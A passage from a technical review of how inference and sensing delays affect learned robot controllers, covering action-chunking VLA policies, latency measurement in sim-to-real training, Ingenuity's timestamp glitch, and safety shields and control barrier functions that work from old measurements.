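With π0.5, every method lost more than a third of its success rate as the delay grew from 5 to 15 steps, and at 15 steps RTC did no better than the naive method. Qu and colleagues explain that committed actions make up a larger part of the chunk at longer delays, so the policy tends to continue the old movement even when the scene requires a different one. Part of the drop also came from the robot carrying out 15 actions per chunk at the longest delay instead of 10.

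Success rates from different papers can't be combined into one ranking. On LIBERO, naive execution with π0.5 at a delay of 5 steps succeeded 95 percent of the time in tests by Qu and colleagues and 90 percent in tests by Jiang and colleagues. At 15 steps, Qu's group measured 32 percent and Jiang's 76 percent. Zhu, Wu and colleagues measured only 60 percent at 4 steps. The papers differ in how many actions from each chunk the robot carries out, and probably in how they trained the policies.

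In their own paper, Jiang and colleagues report the smallest losses. With FutureRTC, the success rate of π0.5 fell only from 94 to 89 percent as the delay grew from 5 to 20 steps. LIBERO suits this method because little moves there except the robot and the objects it handles.

Choosing among candidates helped more when the delay was longer. Zhu, Wu and colleagues found no gain on LIBERO at a delay of one step, where the new observation is the same as the old one. At 4 steps, their method raised success from 60 to 63.5 percent with π0.5 and from 51 to 56 percent with GR00T N1.7, another VLA. On Kinetix at the same delay, it reached 77 percent, against 62 for RTC. On a real two-armed robot, it raised success on three household tasks from 60 to 82 percent, with 50 trials per task. Choosing with the old observation reached only 65 percent, so most of the gain came from the newer information.

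The real-robot evidence on long delays is weaker. Qu and colleagues controlled a small arm in Minnesota from a server in New York, with a total latency of 0.8 to 0.9 seconds. JEPA-Tuner placed a cube correctly in 80 percent of trials on a simple task and 60 percent on a harder one, compared with 65 and 45 percent for naive execution. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so JEPA-Tuner led by only three trials on each task. Across this arm and a larger robot, naive execution succeeded in 45 of 80 trials when the policy started computing 0.5 seconds ahead and in 54 of 80 when it started 0.67 or 1 second ahead. With static objects and so few trials, these tests cannot show how quickly performance falls with latency.

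### Smooth motion and fast reaction

In the same real-robot tests, trained RTC had the smallest jumps between chunks in all eight conditions, but a lower success rate than JEPA-Tuner in six of them. In *FASTER*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that research on VLAs has focused on smoothness and neglected reaction time, the time between a sudden event and the robot's response.

An event can occur at any point in the cycle. At best, it happens just before a computation starts, and the response takes one computation time, C. At worst, it happens just after a computation starts, and the robot also has to wait for the next one. If E is the time the robot spends carrying out each chunk, the average reaction time is

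- 1.5·C + 0.5·E when the robot stops to compute,
- C + 0.5·E when it computes in motion.

With a computation of 100 ms and 25 actions per chunk at 50 per second, the average reaction time is 400 ms if motion pauses for the computation and 350 ms if it continues. Computing in motion therefore removes every pause but shortens the reaction by only an eighth. Replanning every 5 actions, as often as the computation allows, lowers the average to 150 ms. RTC and VLASH leave this timing unchanged. By the same formula, a 7 ms correction at every 20 ms control step responds in about 17 ms, although it only adjusts an existing plan.

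Lu and colleagues found that the first few actions of a chunk can be generated in very few denoising steps, presumably because the present situation largely determines them. Their program therefore completes the first action in one denoising step instead of ten and sends it to the robot while refining the others. If the robot will use only a few actions from the chunk, the program stops once those are ready. With π0.5 on an RTX 4090, the time to the first action fell from 80 to 62 ms, and the calculated average reaction time from 130 to 112 ms. The gain is modest because the backbone still has to finish before the first denoising step. X-VLA, which spends more of its time on denoising, improved from 180 to 78 ms.

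They then taught a robot arm to play table tennis from about 14 minutes of demonstrations. The version that stopped to compute failed to respond to the ball. Trained RTC swung more smoothly than naive execution and scored moderately higher. FASTER scored highest because it started moving earlier and had time to turn the racket.

Frequent replanning means more switches between chunks, each of which can disturb a delicate movement. *React When You Need To* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts a new computation early only when the scene changes. Up to 15 times a second, a small network compares the current image with the one used to compute the current chunk and estimates how far the planned actions now are from what a person would do. It learned this from demonstrations in which something moved, by comparing the policy's plan with what the demonstrator did. If the estimate exceeds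 a threshold twice in a row, the policy starts computing immediately, and the robot gradually blends the old chunk into the new one.

They ran 20 trials of each of three tasks with a real arm and π0.5. In two tasks, the arm had to move a cube past an obstacle, which was stationary in one and a hand that kept blocking the way in the other. In the third, it had to place an object on a plate that somebody kept moving. The gap in the table is the number of control steps between the end of one computation and the start of the next, at 30 steps a second.

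| Method | Stationary obstacle | Moving hand | Moving plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop to compute | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Fixed gap of 5 steps | 30% | 15% | 60% |
| Fixed gap of 45 steps | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| RTC | 0% | 15% | 40% |
| New computation when the scene changes | 100% | 100% | 85% |

With a gap of 45 steps and a computation time of 5, the average reaction time is about a second, which is too slow to avoid a hand. A gap of 5 steps reduces it to a third of a second, but the robot then usually failed to grasp the cube. Wu, Li and colleagues attribute such failures to frequent merging of chunks. That does not fully explain the result for RTC, which never grasped the cube with a gap of 20 steps in the stationary-obstacle task, while a fixed gap of 25 steps without RTC succeeded every time. The detector was trained on the same kinds of disturbance used in the tests, so its performance on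 unfamiliar events remains unknown.

### Improving a slow policy by reinforcement learning

Most of these methods learn from demonstrations or need no training. Reinforcement learning could improve a VLA further on the robot itself, but inference delay then causes the mismatched records described earlier. In August 2026, Zhu, Khalil and colleagues introduced ARLI to address this. It builds on DSRL, which freezes the VLA and trains a small network to choose the random numbers from which denoising starts. Different starting numbers lead to different chunks, so the network can steer the VLA towards chunks that earn more reward.

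ARLI adds the committed actions to the small network's input, which gives it the augmented state. It also uses a second, newer observation. The backbone takes about two thirds of the computation in π0, and the starting numbers are not needed until it finishes, so the small network can wait and use an observation from that moment.

Zhu, Khalil and colleagues also bound what the delay can cost. Let k be the number of actions in a chunk, d the delay in steps and γ the discount. Let ω be the largest difference in expected return that can result from deciding the next chunk d steps early, once, and acting without delay afterwards. The learned policy then falls short of the best undelayed chunk policy by at most

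ω / (1 − γ^(k−d)).

Each decision loses at most ω, and dividing by the denominator sums the discounted losses of all future decisions, one every k − d steps. Like the lost value described earlier, ω is zero in a deterministic system. With a discount of 0.999 and 20 new actions per decision, the multiplier is about 50, so the bound is loose unless ω is small. The bound also compares against a policy that acts in chunks, so it leaves out the return lost by not reacting within a chunk. The proof assumes the data include the best chunks, and it covers ordinary Q-learning on whole chunks, which is similar to ARLI but not the same.

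In simulation, ARLI learned faster than DSRL and reached higher success rates on three Kinetix tasks with a delay of 4 steps and on a two-arm robot task with a delay of 20 steps. It also beat a small network that corrected every action using the current observation. Zhu, Khalil and colleagues limited that network to small corrections to stop it from relearning the task from scratch.

ARLI was trained on a real two-armed robot to plug in a power connector, put a shoe into a narrow bag, and pick up a bag and set it down in a given position. The policy, π0.5, ran at 60 actions a second with a delay of 10 steps, or 167 ms. ARLI's success rate rose from around 40 percent to nearly 100 percent on all three tasks after 100 to 125 training episodes. DSRL, whether it stopped to compute or used RTC, struggled to reach 80 percent in the same time on the connector and bag-placement tasks, and took nearly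 twice as long to match ARLI on the shoe task.

Most of this improvement came from the committed actions. A version of ARLI without the newer observation did about as well on two of the three tasks but worse at placing the bag. RTC lengthened the denoising on this robot, so the backbone accounted for only 40 percent of the computation, and the newer observation was still 7 steps old instead of 10. In simulation with a delay of 4 steps, a newer observation helped significantly only if it was at most 2 steps old with RTC, or 1 step without it.

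## Late and lost sensing on real machines

The timing of measurements can change during a run, as it did on the sixth Martian flight of NASA's Ingenuity helicopter on 22 May 2021. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's chief pilot, describes that flight in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*.

### A lost image on Mars

Ingenuity measured its own acceleration and rotation and added these up over time to estimate its position, speed and tilt. The control system reacted to the estimate 500 times a second. Small errors accumulate in such a sum, so a downward-facing camera took 30 images a second to correct them. For each image, the software used the timestamp to predict where rocks and ripples should appear, then used the difference between the prediction and the image to correct the estimate.

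About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch dropped one image and left every later image with a wrong timestamp. The software then compared each image with a prediction for a different moment, and kept correcting errors that did not exist. The helicopter sped up, slowed down and rocked back and forth for the rest of the flight, tilting by more than 20 degrees. Grip does not give the size of the timestamp error. If it was one frame, or 33 ms, the helicopter would have moved 13 cm in that time at its cruising speed of 4 metres a second. The false error also changed whenever the helicopter changed speed or tilted, so each correction created a new false error.

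Ingenuity still landed within about 5 metres of its target. Grip credits the control system's stability margin, which engineers had designed to tolerate large errors, including timing errors. The software also ignores the camera in the last phase of descent. Once it did, the helicopter stopped oscillating, levelled out and touched down at the planned speed.

Engineers designed this controller entirely by hand, but a learned policy that receives its state from a similar estimator could fail in the same way. The lost image alone would have removed only one correction, but the wrong timestamps made every later correction wrong. A controller that relies on timestamps therefore needs an independent way to check them, such as testing whether the disagreement between camera and motion sensors grows with speed. It also needs to be able to keep working without the sensor, at least briefly, since Ingenuity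 flew better with no images than with mistimed ones.

### Measuring latency and simulating it

A learned controller gets its tolerance for delay from training, which usually takes place in a simulator. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report in *Sim-to-Real* that their simulator carried out motor commands and returned the new state instantly, so policies that walked well in simulation oscillated and fell on hardware.

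Tan and colleagues measured the latency of Minitaur, a four-legged robot, by sending a motor a short pulse and timing how long the sensors took to report movement. The delay was 3 ms for the microcontroller that drives the motors and typically 15 to 19 ms, or two to four control steps, for the computer that ran the policy. They then changed the simulator to store past observations and give the policy observations delayed by the right amount, interpolating between stored values when needed.

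Tan and colleagues added latency to their simulator and made its motor model more accurate. To test these improvements, they trained 100 controllers in each of three settings and ran the best three from each on the robot. Controllers from the standard simulator performed poorly, even those trained with random pushes. Controllers from the improved simulator performed about as well on the robot as in simulation. This comparison does not isolate the effect of latency because the motor model also changed, but they report that controllers failed on the robot if either improvement was missing.

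*Robotic Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abelian and colleagues, 2023) reports five separately measured latencies for a robot at Google DeepMind. On average, ball positions were 40 ms old, the positions of the arm and its moving base were 29 and 33 ms old, and commands took 71 ms to affect the arm and 64.5 ms to affect the base. For each episode, the simulator drew every latency at random from a normal distribution around its measured average.

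They then trained other policies with 0, 20, 50 or 150 percent of the measured latency and tested those that had learned well in simulation on the real robot. A perfect score was 2. Policies trained with the measured latency averaged 1.83, and those trained with half of it averaged 1.33. The other groups did very poorly, including the one trained with 150 percent, so overestimating the delay does not give a safety margin. One policy trained without latency still scored 1.54, so a single successful transfer is weak evidence that a training setup works.

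The same team repeated the test with a ball-catching robot. Policies trained with 0, 20 or 50 percent of the assumed latency caught at most 10 percent of balls, but those trained with 100 and 150 percent performed about equally well. This surprising result led the team to find a mistake in a configuration file, and the true latency was close to the 150 percent value.

In a separate test, D'Ambrosio and colleagues delayed the ball measurements of trained table tennis policies. Performance held until the latency reached 150 ms, after which nearly every ball hit the net. Policies trained with the wrong latency also failed, but that study changed how late the arm responded as well as how late the measurements arrived. A policy may cope with late ball measurements more easily than with an arm that moves at an unexpected time.

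### How late real machines are

More recent work measures latency in several ways. In *Booster Gym* (2025), a humanoid's onboard computer commanded a joint to move and timed the first change in the joint reading. Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, commanded the motors of a $300 robot to follow a wave and calculated the time shift that best aligned the command with the movement. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) searched for the simulator settings that best reproduced recorded movements and estimated a delay of 7.5 ms for two robots, ANYmal and Tytan.

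Tracking error can also reveal the delay. According to *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026), the robot Ace's racket lags behind its commanded path by a distance roughly proportional to its speed, up to 12.8 cm at 22 metres a second. Dividing that distance by the speed gives a delay of 5.8 ms.

Cameras add much more latency. In *Reflex*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to catch thrown boxes and measured a median latency of 69 ms between camera and control. The table compares measured latencies with the range each group simulated.

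| Machine | Source | Measured | Simulated in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitaur, four legs | Tan and colleagues | 15–19 ms | 0–40 ms |
| Booster humanoid | *Booster Gym* | 9–12 ms | 0–20 ms |
| Mini Pupper 2, four legs | Weddington and colleagues | 76 ms | 66–86 ms |
| Unitree G1 humanoid, catching | Jia and colleagues | 69 ms | 20–60 ms |

The catching robot's latency is outside the range its controller trained on, although the training of its vision network added another 40 ms of lag.

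Median delays also don't show how slow the slowest cases are. For a humanoid that plays tennis, *POINT* (2026) estimates a median of 31 ms between measuring the ball and sending the first command that uses the measurement, but one case in twenty took 129 ms or more. The policy's computation took only 0.27 ms at the median. A designer who simulated only delays near the median would leave out the cases in which the robot is most likely to miss.

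### Hardware results with and without simulated delay

Several recent reports state that policies fail on hardware unless their training includes delay. In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), the policy for a drone that lands on its wheels could not be transferred to hardware until training included a 20 ms observation delay and a model of the motors. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) names actuator delay and joint friction as the two things that had to be varied in training for the two-legged robot Bolt. In *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (2025), a humanoid jittered unless its training included delay. These reports describe the builders' experience but give no success rates, and the drone result does not separate the effect of delay from that of motor behaviour.

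In an older experiment, Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm with random variation in the time between control steps, and it succeeded in 89 percent of real trials. Without that variation in training, success fell to 29 percent, according to Sandha, Garcia and colleagues in *Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays*.

Correcting for latency while the robot runs can also make a large difference. *STDArm* (2025) takes policies trained on demonstrations from a stationary arm and runs them on a moving platform, using a program that predicts the platform's movement and compensates for it. With the program's latency set to zero or to half a second, the prediction didn't noticeably help. With an estimate of the actual latency, the arm succeeded in 14 of 15 trials in one condition and 13 of 15 in another, compared with 3 and 4 for the unmodified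 policy. Part of that improvement came from another component that smooths the robot's actions.

*EgoThumb* (2026) reports that a wearable robotic thumb never succeeded without latency matching. That test disabled both sensor alignment and compensation for computation time, so it does not show which one mattered.

Training the box-catching humanoid without delay lowered its success rate by 5 to 11 percentage points at every delay tested, though this comparison used only one random seed. The complete system, trained with delay, caught 65 percent of boxes thrown by people from 2.5 metres and 40 percent from 5 metres. Human catchers managed 85 and 68 percent.

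### Walking on slow motors

On the Mini Pupper 2, a policy can adapt to long delays and poor feedback. The robot's $8 motors respond after 76 ms, whereas the $200 to $500 motors on research robots respond in under 5 ms. The cheaper motors also give usable readings only for position, since their speed and effort readings stay near zero.

Weddington and colleagues trained four types of network with the delay simulated. Only an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from step to step in its memory, learned a stable gait directly. A plain network without memory needed a training schedule that gradually increased the delay, and then at least six settings tuned by hand on the robot. Another recurrent network and a transformer did not learn to walk within the training budget.

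On the robot, the LSTM policy took only 6 of its 60 inputs from real sensors, which measured the body's rotation and tilt. A small network predicted the joint readings from the commands, because joint speeds calculated from the real positions were so noisy that the policy worked better without measured joint readings. The policy produced a steady walking rhythm of 2.8 cycles a second by itself and used the tilt measurements for balance. In a test on simulated observations, its output kept its rhythm even when the joint readings were delayed by another 320 ms.

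A gait can continue like this because each step resembles the last, but a robot that has to catch a box has no such pattern to rely on. The study also did not report how the LSTM policy walks when trained without the delay, so its results do not show how much of the success comes from simulating the delay.

### What a wide range of delays costs

Domain randomisation varies the simulated conditions from one episode to the next. Training with a wide range of delays prepares the policy for more situations, but it reduces performance if the policy cannot identify the current delay. In the earlier example of an object on a line, the controller multiplies the latest reading by a fixed gain. To remain stable at every delay from 0 to 4 steps, the gain must stay below 0.347, the limit for 4 steps. If the real delay is zero, the controller then removes only about a third of the error at each step,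 while a gain of 1 would remove all of it.

Tan and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied latency together with mass, friction and other properties. Across the simulated test conditions, controllers trained with variation had more consistent returns but a lower average. A controller trained without it had a higher peak return, but it could drop sharply when conditions changed. Variation still helped on the robot, but they advise using it only when necessary.

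In *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery*, random delay in every simulated robot made training difficult, so the team instead gave half of the robots a constant delay of one step and the rest none. Training went faster, and the real humanoid stopped jittering.

Training with delays drawn from a narrow range around a measured value avoids much of the performance loss that a wide range causes. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important properties first and then varying only what remains uncertain. Drone researchers often do this. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) draws a delay between 30 and 40 ms for each episode, a range chosen from measurements of the deployed system. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor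 Quadrotors* (2026) models separate delays for the motors, the sensors and the state estimator, and varies other properties only slightly because too much variation hurts performance.

Training on a wide range of delays is harder to avoid when nobody knows the latency in advance. Malmir, Josifovski and colleagues (2023), in *DiAReL*, assumed only that a real robot arm's latency would stay below 0.3 seconds, and drew a delay from that range for each simulated episode. At 50 actions a second, this meant up to 15 pending actions. One version of their policy received those actions. Another received estimates of the disturbances acting on the arm, calculated from the difference between the commands sent and the commands that would explain its movement. The version with disturbance estimates held the arm more steadily at its target, both in simulation and on the real arm. Disturbance estimates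 have an advantage if the machine doesn't carry out commands exactly, because pending actions are then a misleading guide to where the arm will be.

### Telling the policy how late it is

A policy that receives the current delay as input can train on a wide range of delays and adjust its behavior to each. Sandha and colleagues tested this with Time-in-State RL, which gives the policy the measured time needed to compute an action and the measured time between sensor readings.

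One study used a 1/18-scale car that steers by camera. Computation took 15 to 20 ms on the car's graphics chip and up to 34 ms on its main processor, and camera images arrived 20 to 45 ms apart at a nominal rate of 30 a second. The researchers used PPO to train two kinds of policy in simulation with computation times from 10 to 120 ms, but only one kind received the timing. They then added artificial delay on the real car and counted the completed laps out of 24 attempts.

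| Computation time | Policy told the timing | Policy not told |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 20 laps | 20 laps |
| 60 ms | 17 laps | 11 laps |
| 100 ms | 13 laps | 7 laps |

A difference of six laps in 24 could be chance, but the same difference at both longer delays makes that less likely. The informed policies slowed from 1.50 to 1.40 metres a second as the delay grew, while the others stayed near 1.45. At 1.40 metres a second, the car travels 14 cm in 100 ms, on a track 52 cm wide. Information about the delay helped the car drive more cautiously, even though the policy did not receive its pending actions.

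*Chronos Policy* (Wang, Clark and Song, 2026) applies the idea to policies that learn from demonstrations and output action chunks. Each observation is labeled with the time the sensor took it, and each planned action with the time the robot should execute it. Both times are varied during training. The table shows success rates in a simulated task where a robot picks objects from a conveyor belt. In the tests with changed timing, images arrived at irregular rates and up to 50 ms late.

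| Policy | Normal timing | Changed timing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on fixed timing | 73.1% | 15.6% |
| Trained on varied timing, no timestamps | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| Trained on varied timing, with timestamps | 82.0% | 77.6% |

Varying the timing without giving the policy timestamps gained 45 points under changed timing but lost 20 under normal timing. Adding timestamps removed that loss. They mattered even more when a robot had to combine images and force measurements that arrived at different rates. There, varying the timing without timestamps cut success under normal timing from 61.6 to 29.8 percent. On real robots, the policy with timestamps scored highest in every condition of three tasks, including placing a cup on a moving saucer. However, its inputs depend on correct timestamps, so a timestamp error like Ingenuity's would mislead it.

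### Losing sight of the object

A camera also loses observations when something blocks its view. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) tested this by hiding the ball from a policy for short periods. With gaps of up to 0.3 seconds, the robot kicked the ball in more than 90 percent of simulated trials and scored in more than half. The real robot behaved similarly, though the evidence for this is qualitative. Training also rewarded the robot for keeping the ball near the centre of its view, which reduces the number of gaps.

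The box-catching humanoid has a harder problem, because its own arms increasingly hide the box just before contact. During training, Jia and colleagues randomly removed observations and gave the controller the newest visible one together with its age. If the box had not been visible in the last 25 frames, the program set the box's position and speed to zero and used a separate input to mark these values as missing. The vision network also uses 25 past images to infer the box's motion, and removing this history cut success in simulation by 36 to 40 points.

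Prediction can also compensate for longer delays if the object moves predictably. In *Learning coordinated badminton skills for legged manipulators* (2025), the robot took an average of 0.375 seconds, and up to 0.517, to turn its camera images into a target for the racket. The policy receives that target and the time left until the racket should meet the shuttlecock, so the robot can start moving based on old images as long as the predicted flight remains accurate.

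## Keeping a controller safe on old information

A policy that handles delay well on average can still cause an accident if something changes after its last measurement. Engineers therefore often add a separate component that checks every proposed action and overrides dangerous ones. Under delay, this component also has to judge danger from an old state.

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 25 m to stop. If its information is late, it keeps driving at full speed, and each half second of delay adds 5 m. At a delay of 1.5 seconds, the car needs 40 m. A pedestrian who can move 1 m every half second may by then be 3 m from where the sensors last detected them. This raises the safe distance to 43 m, without counting how far the pedestrian walks while the car brakes.

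Now suppose the newest reading is 1.5 seconds old and shows a pedestrian 30 m ahead. A safety check that treats the reading as current compares 30 m with the 25 m needed to stop and lets the car drive on. But the car has covered 15 m since the reading, and the pedestrian may have moved closer too, leaving as little as 12 m between them. In that case, even if the car brakes immediately, it will still be moving at about 7 m/s when it reaches the pedestrian.

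### Safety as a game against the environment

Designers often work out which actions a shield should replace by treating control as a game between two players. The agent chooses the machine's actions, and the environment controls everything else and tries to cause an accident. The designer lists the possible states, the moves open to each player, and the unsafe states.

A program solves this game before the machine runs. It deletes the unsafe states, then every state from which the environment can force the game into a deleted one, and repeats the second step until no more states qualify. In each remaining state, the agent has at least one action that keeps the game among the remaining states, so it can stay safe indefinitely. The shield stores all such actions for each of these states. If the policy proposes one of them, the shield passes it on, and otherwise it substitutes one. The method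 requires no knowledge of how the policy works, so the policy can be a neural network.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) extended this method to measurements that arrive in order and at most d steps late. Its shield uses the augmented state, but replaces the belief with the set of all states that the machine could have reached since the last measurement. The shield approves an action only if that action is safe in every one of them.

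*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) illustrates the problem with a robot on a grid 7 fields wide and 9 high, where the fields (4, 4) and (6, 7) are forbidden. In each step, the robot moves by up to one field, and then the environment pushes it by up to one field. Suppose the robot is at (5, 5) and has to choose three moves before it learns about any of the pushes. Every sequence of three moves leaves it within three fields of a forbidden field, so three pushes can carry it there. If it had to choose only two moves blindly, it could move right twice, and two pushes could not carry it onto a forbidden field. A state that is safe with a short delay can therefore be unsafe with a longer one.

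The program finds these states by increasing the delay one step at a time:

1. It solves the game without delay.
2. For a delay of one step, it takes each state together with each possible pending action and lists the states that the next measurement could show. It allows a new action only if the solution without delay allows it in all of them.
3. If no action passes, the pending action was already a mistake, so the program removes it from the actions allowed one step earlier.
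4. It uses the result for one step to build the result for two steps, and so on.

If the agent cannot stay safe under a short delay when it starts from a given state, it cannot do so under a longer one, so the program deletes such states before each increase in the delay. This avoids much of the work of solving the full augmented problem at once.

The shield also has to choose a replacement when several actions are safe. Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried two scores, averaged over the states the machine might be in. One is the number of steps to the nearest unsafe state, and the other is the longest delay under which the state can still be kept safe. Cano Córdoba proved that the two can differ by any amount. For example, if the environment never has a choice of moves, an agent that remembers its actions can always work out its current state. It can then stay safe under any delay, even when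 an unsafe state is one step away.

### Tests in a driving simulator and on a grid

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, after making its standard autonomous driver more reckless. They built shields for delays of 0 to 3 control steps of half a second each. In one scenario, the car approached a crossing at the same time as another car, and data on the other car's position and speed arrived late. With no delay, the shield braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it intervened earlier and for longer. It also switched on and off several times, because it was designed for the worst the other car could do, which often did not happen.

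In the other scenario, a pedestrian was near a crosswalk. The shield had to keep the car at or below 2 m/s within 5 m of a pedestrian who was closer to the crosswalk than the car was. It again braked earlier as the delay grew, because the pedestrian might be closer than at the last measurement. The car avoided collisions in every crossing scenario tested and never broke the pedestrian rule.

These tests show that the shields can work, but not how much the delay-resilient version helps, because there is no collision rate for a shield that ignores the delay. The simulated car also occasionally entered states for which the shield had no safe action stored, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute to their model rounding distances to steps of 2 m. The guarantee did not apply at those moments, and the car probably stayed safe because the model is designed to overestimate acceleration and underestimate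 braking. As published, the model also counts two cars as colliding whenever they are equally far from the crossing, even at 50 m. Unless this is a misprint, the shield must have braked in many harmless situations.

Computing the shield for the crossing took 1.5 seconds with no delay, and 13, 48 and 167 seconds for delays of one, two and three steps. The pedestrian shield took 9, 34 and 119 seconds for the same three delays. Each further step of delay multiplies the time by about 3.5, slightly more than the number of actions (accelerate, brake and coast). Each step here lasts half a second, so a delay of 1.5 seconds is three steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the same delay would be 15 steps, and at the same growth rate the computation would take about 18 years.

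One remedy is to remember only the last few pending actions, so that the computation grows exponentially only with the number remembered. However, the shield must then allow for every possible sequence of forgotten actions, which makes it more cautious. Cano Córdoba proved that with a delay of d steps and m remembered actions, the agent can stay safe only from states at least d − m + 1 steps from leaving the safe region. With a delay of 15 steps and three remembered actions, that is 13 steps.

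The loss in performance is clearest in a second test, where a robot collects treasures on a grid and must never collide with a child who chases it at random. In the table, a "list" shield gives the robot the safe actions to choose from, and a "replacing" shield uses the distance to danger to correct unsafe choices. The numbers are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
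|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures, list shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Treasures, replacing shield | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions, list shield | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |
| Interventions, replacing shield | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collects almost 40 percent fewer treasures under either shield, and about half of that loss or more comes from the first step of delay. The robot must keep further away from where it last observed the child, and some treasures are in dead ends. It also needs to be faster than the child to compensate for the delay, so Cano Córdoba let it move two fields in a step, or three in an L shape, while the child moves one.

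### Keeping the margin from shrinking too fast

A control barrier function avoids the large table. It is a formula h that gives the safety margin in any state, such as the distance to a wall, and it is negative in unsafe states. In discrete time, the simplest rule is

h(x(t+1)) ≥ γ · h(x(t)),

where γ is between 0 and 1. The margin can lose at most a fixed fraction of its value per step. After n steps it is still at least γⁿ times its original value, so it never becomes negative. At each step, a safety filter looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies the rule. As *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains, the allowed loss determines when the filter intervenes. With γ near 0 it steps in only at the last moment, and with γ near 1 it slows the machine early.

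Suppose an object is at rest 10 m from a wall until step 0, when the policy starts moving it toward the wall as fast as the filter allows. With γ = 0.8, the filter permits a move of up to one fifth of the distance at each step. The table compares the results when the filter uses the current distance and when it uses a reading three steps old.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
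| Current distance used | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Old reading used | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

With the old reading, the filter approves every move and the object still goes through the wall at step 6. This is the same mistake as correcting one error repeatedly. By the same formula, the gain must be at most 0.105 to approach without overshooting at a delay of three steps, so the filter would have to halve the permitted moves. Alternatively, the filter can subtract the pending moves from the old reading to get the exact current distance. The object then follows the first row of the table.

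Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, develop this second approach for nonlinear systems in continuous time. In their setting the controller knows the present state, but its commands take effect late. The filter uses a model and the pending commands to predict the state in which the new command will take effect, and checks the margin there. Since only the total length of a constant delay matters for choosing actions, the same idea applies to late measurements. In a simplified form, the rule at the predicted state is

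dh/dt + α·h ≥ r.

The left side does the same job as the discrete rule, with α setting how fast the margin may shrink. The term r on the right allows for prediction errors. It is largest near the limit and almost zero far from it, so that the filter does not interfere when there is plenty of room.

Kiss and colleagues prove what happens if the prediction is wrong. Let ε be the most that a prediction error can change the controller's correction, and μ the size of error that the allowance covers at the limit. If ε is at most μ, the system stays safe. If ε is larger, the margin can become negative, but by no more than about

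(ε − μ)² / (4ασ),

where σ is a second setting of the allowance. The violation therefore grows with the square of the uncovered error. With the settings of their simulation, an error twice as large as the allowance could leave a car up to 2.5 m short of its safe following distance.

Their simulated car starts 105 m behind a slower vehicle, drives at 20 m/s, and responds to commands after 1.2 seconds. A filter that ignored the delay broke both the distance limit and the braking limit. With prediction, the car accelerated as it would have without the delay, only 1.2 seconds later, and kept both limits. When the controller assumed a delay of only 0.6 seconds, the car came too close without the allowance r but stayed within both limits with it.

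In this simulation, the vehicle in front never changes its speed, so the controller has to predict only the results of its own commands. Suppose that vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² during the 1.2 seconds. The gap is then 1.4 m smaller than predicted, and the closing speed is 2.4 m/s higher. If the predicted closing speed was 6 m/s, the true margin would be about 10 m smaller than the filter calculated, mostly because the braking distance is longer. Other road users can therefore cause a much larger prediction error than an inaccurate delay estimate does. A shield built as a game accounts for such behaviour if its model includes it.

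### Unknown delay and unknown dynamics

Predicting over the delay requires an estimate of its length. The filter in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) instead predicts the margin several steps ahead, further than the delay could last. It assumes that the command stays constant and applies the discrete rule to that prediction. A rule about the next step would not help choose a command that takes effect two steps late, because that command cannot affect the margin at the next step.

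In two simulations with delays, a longer horizon kept the system within its limits. In the first, a controller moved an object to a target under a speed limit, with an unknown delay of one step. The object broke its limits with a horizon of one step but not with a horizon of three. In the second, unmodelled dynamics in a two-rotor aircraft's tilt control delayed its response. The aircraft broke its limits when the filter looked 8 steps (40 ms) ahead, but not when it looked 20 steps ahead for horizontal movement and 80 for vertical movement.

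The method is easy to apply, but these results do not guarantee safety. The filter's model omits the delay, so it treats each command as taking effect at once and leaves out commands still pending. A longer horizon seems to compensate by making the filter act earlier. To choose the horizon, the designer needs a rough estimate of the longest delay, and the method applies only to linear models.

The group that designed the packets of planned commands for lossy links also has a method for systems whose equations are partly unknown. Akbarzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Driven Krasovskii-Based Approach for Safety Controller Design*, compute a controller and a safety certificate from a single recorded run. The certificate is a score B for the current and past states. It is below a level β for every permitted start and at least β whenever the system enters the unsafe region. The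 controller ensures that at each step

B(next) ≤ λ·B(now) + c,

where λ is below 1 and c is the most that a disturbance can add. If c is at most (1 − λ)β, a score below β stays below β, so the system never enters the unsafe region. Unlike the shields, the computation does not grow with the delay.

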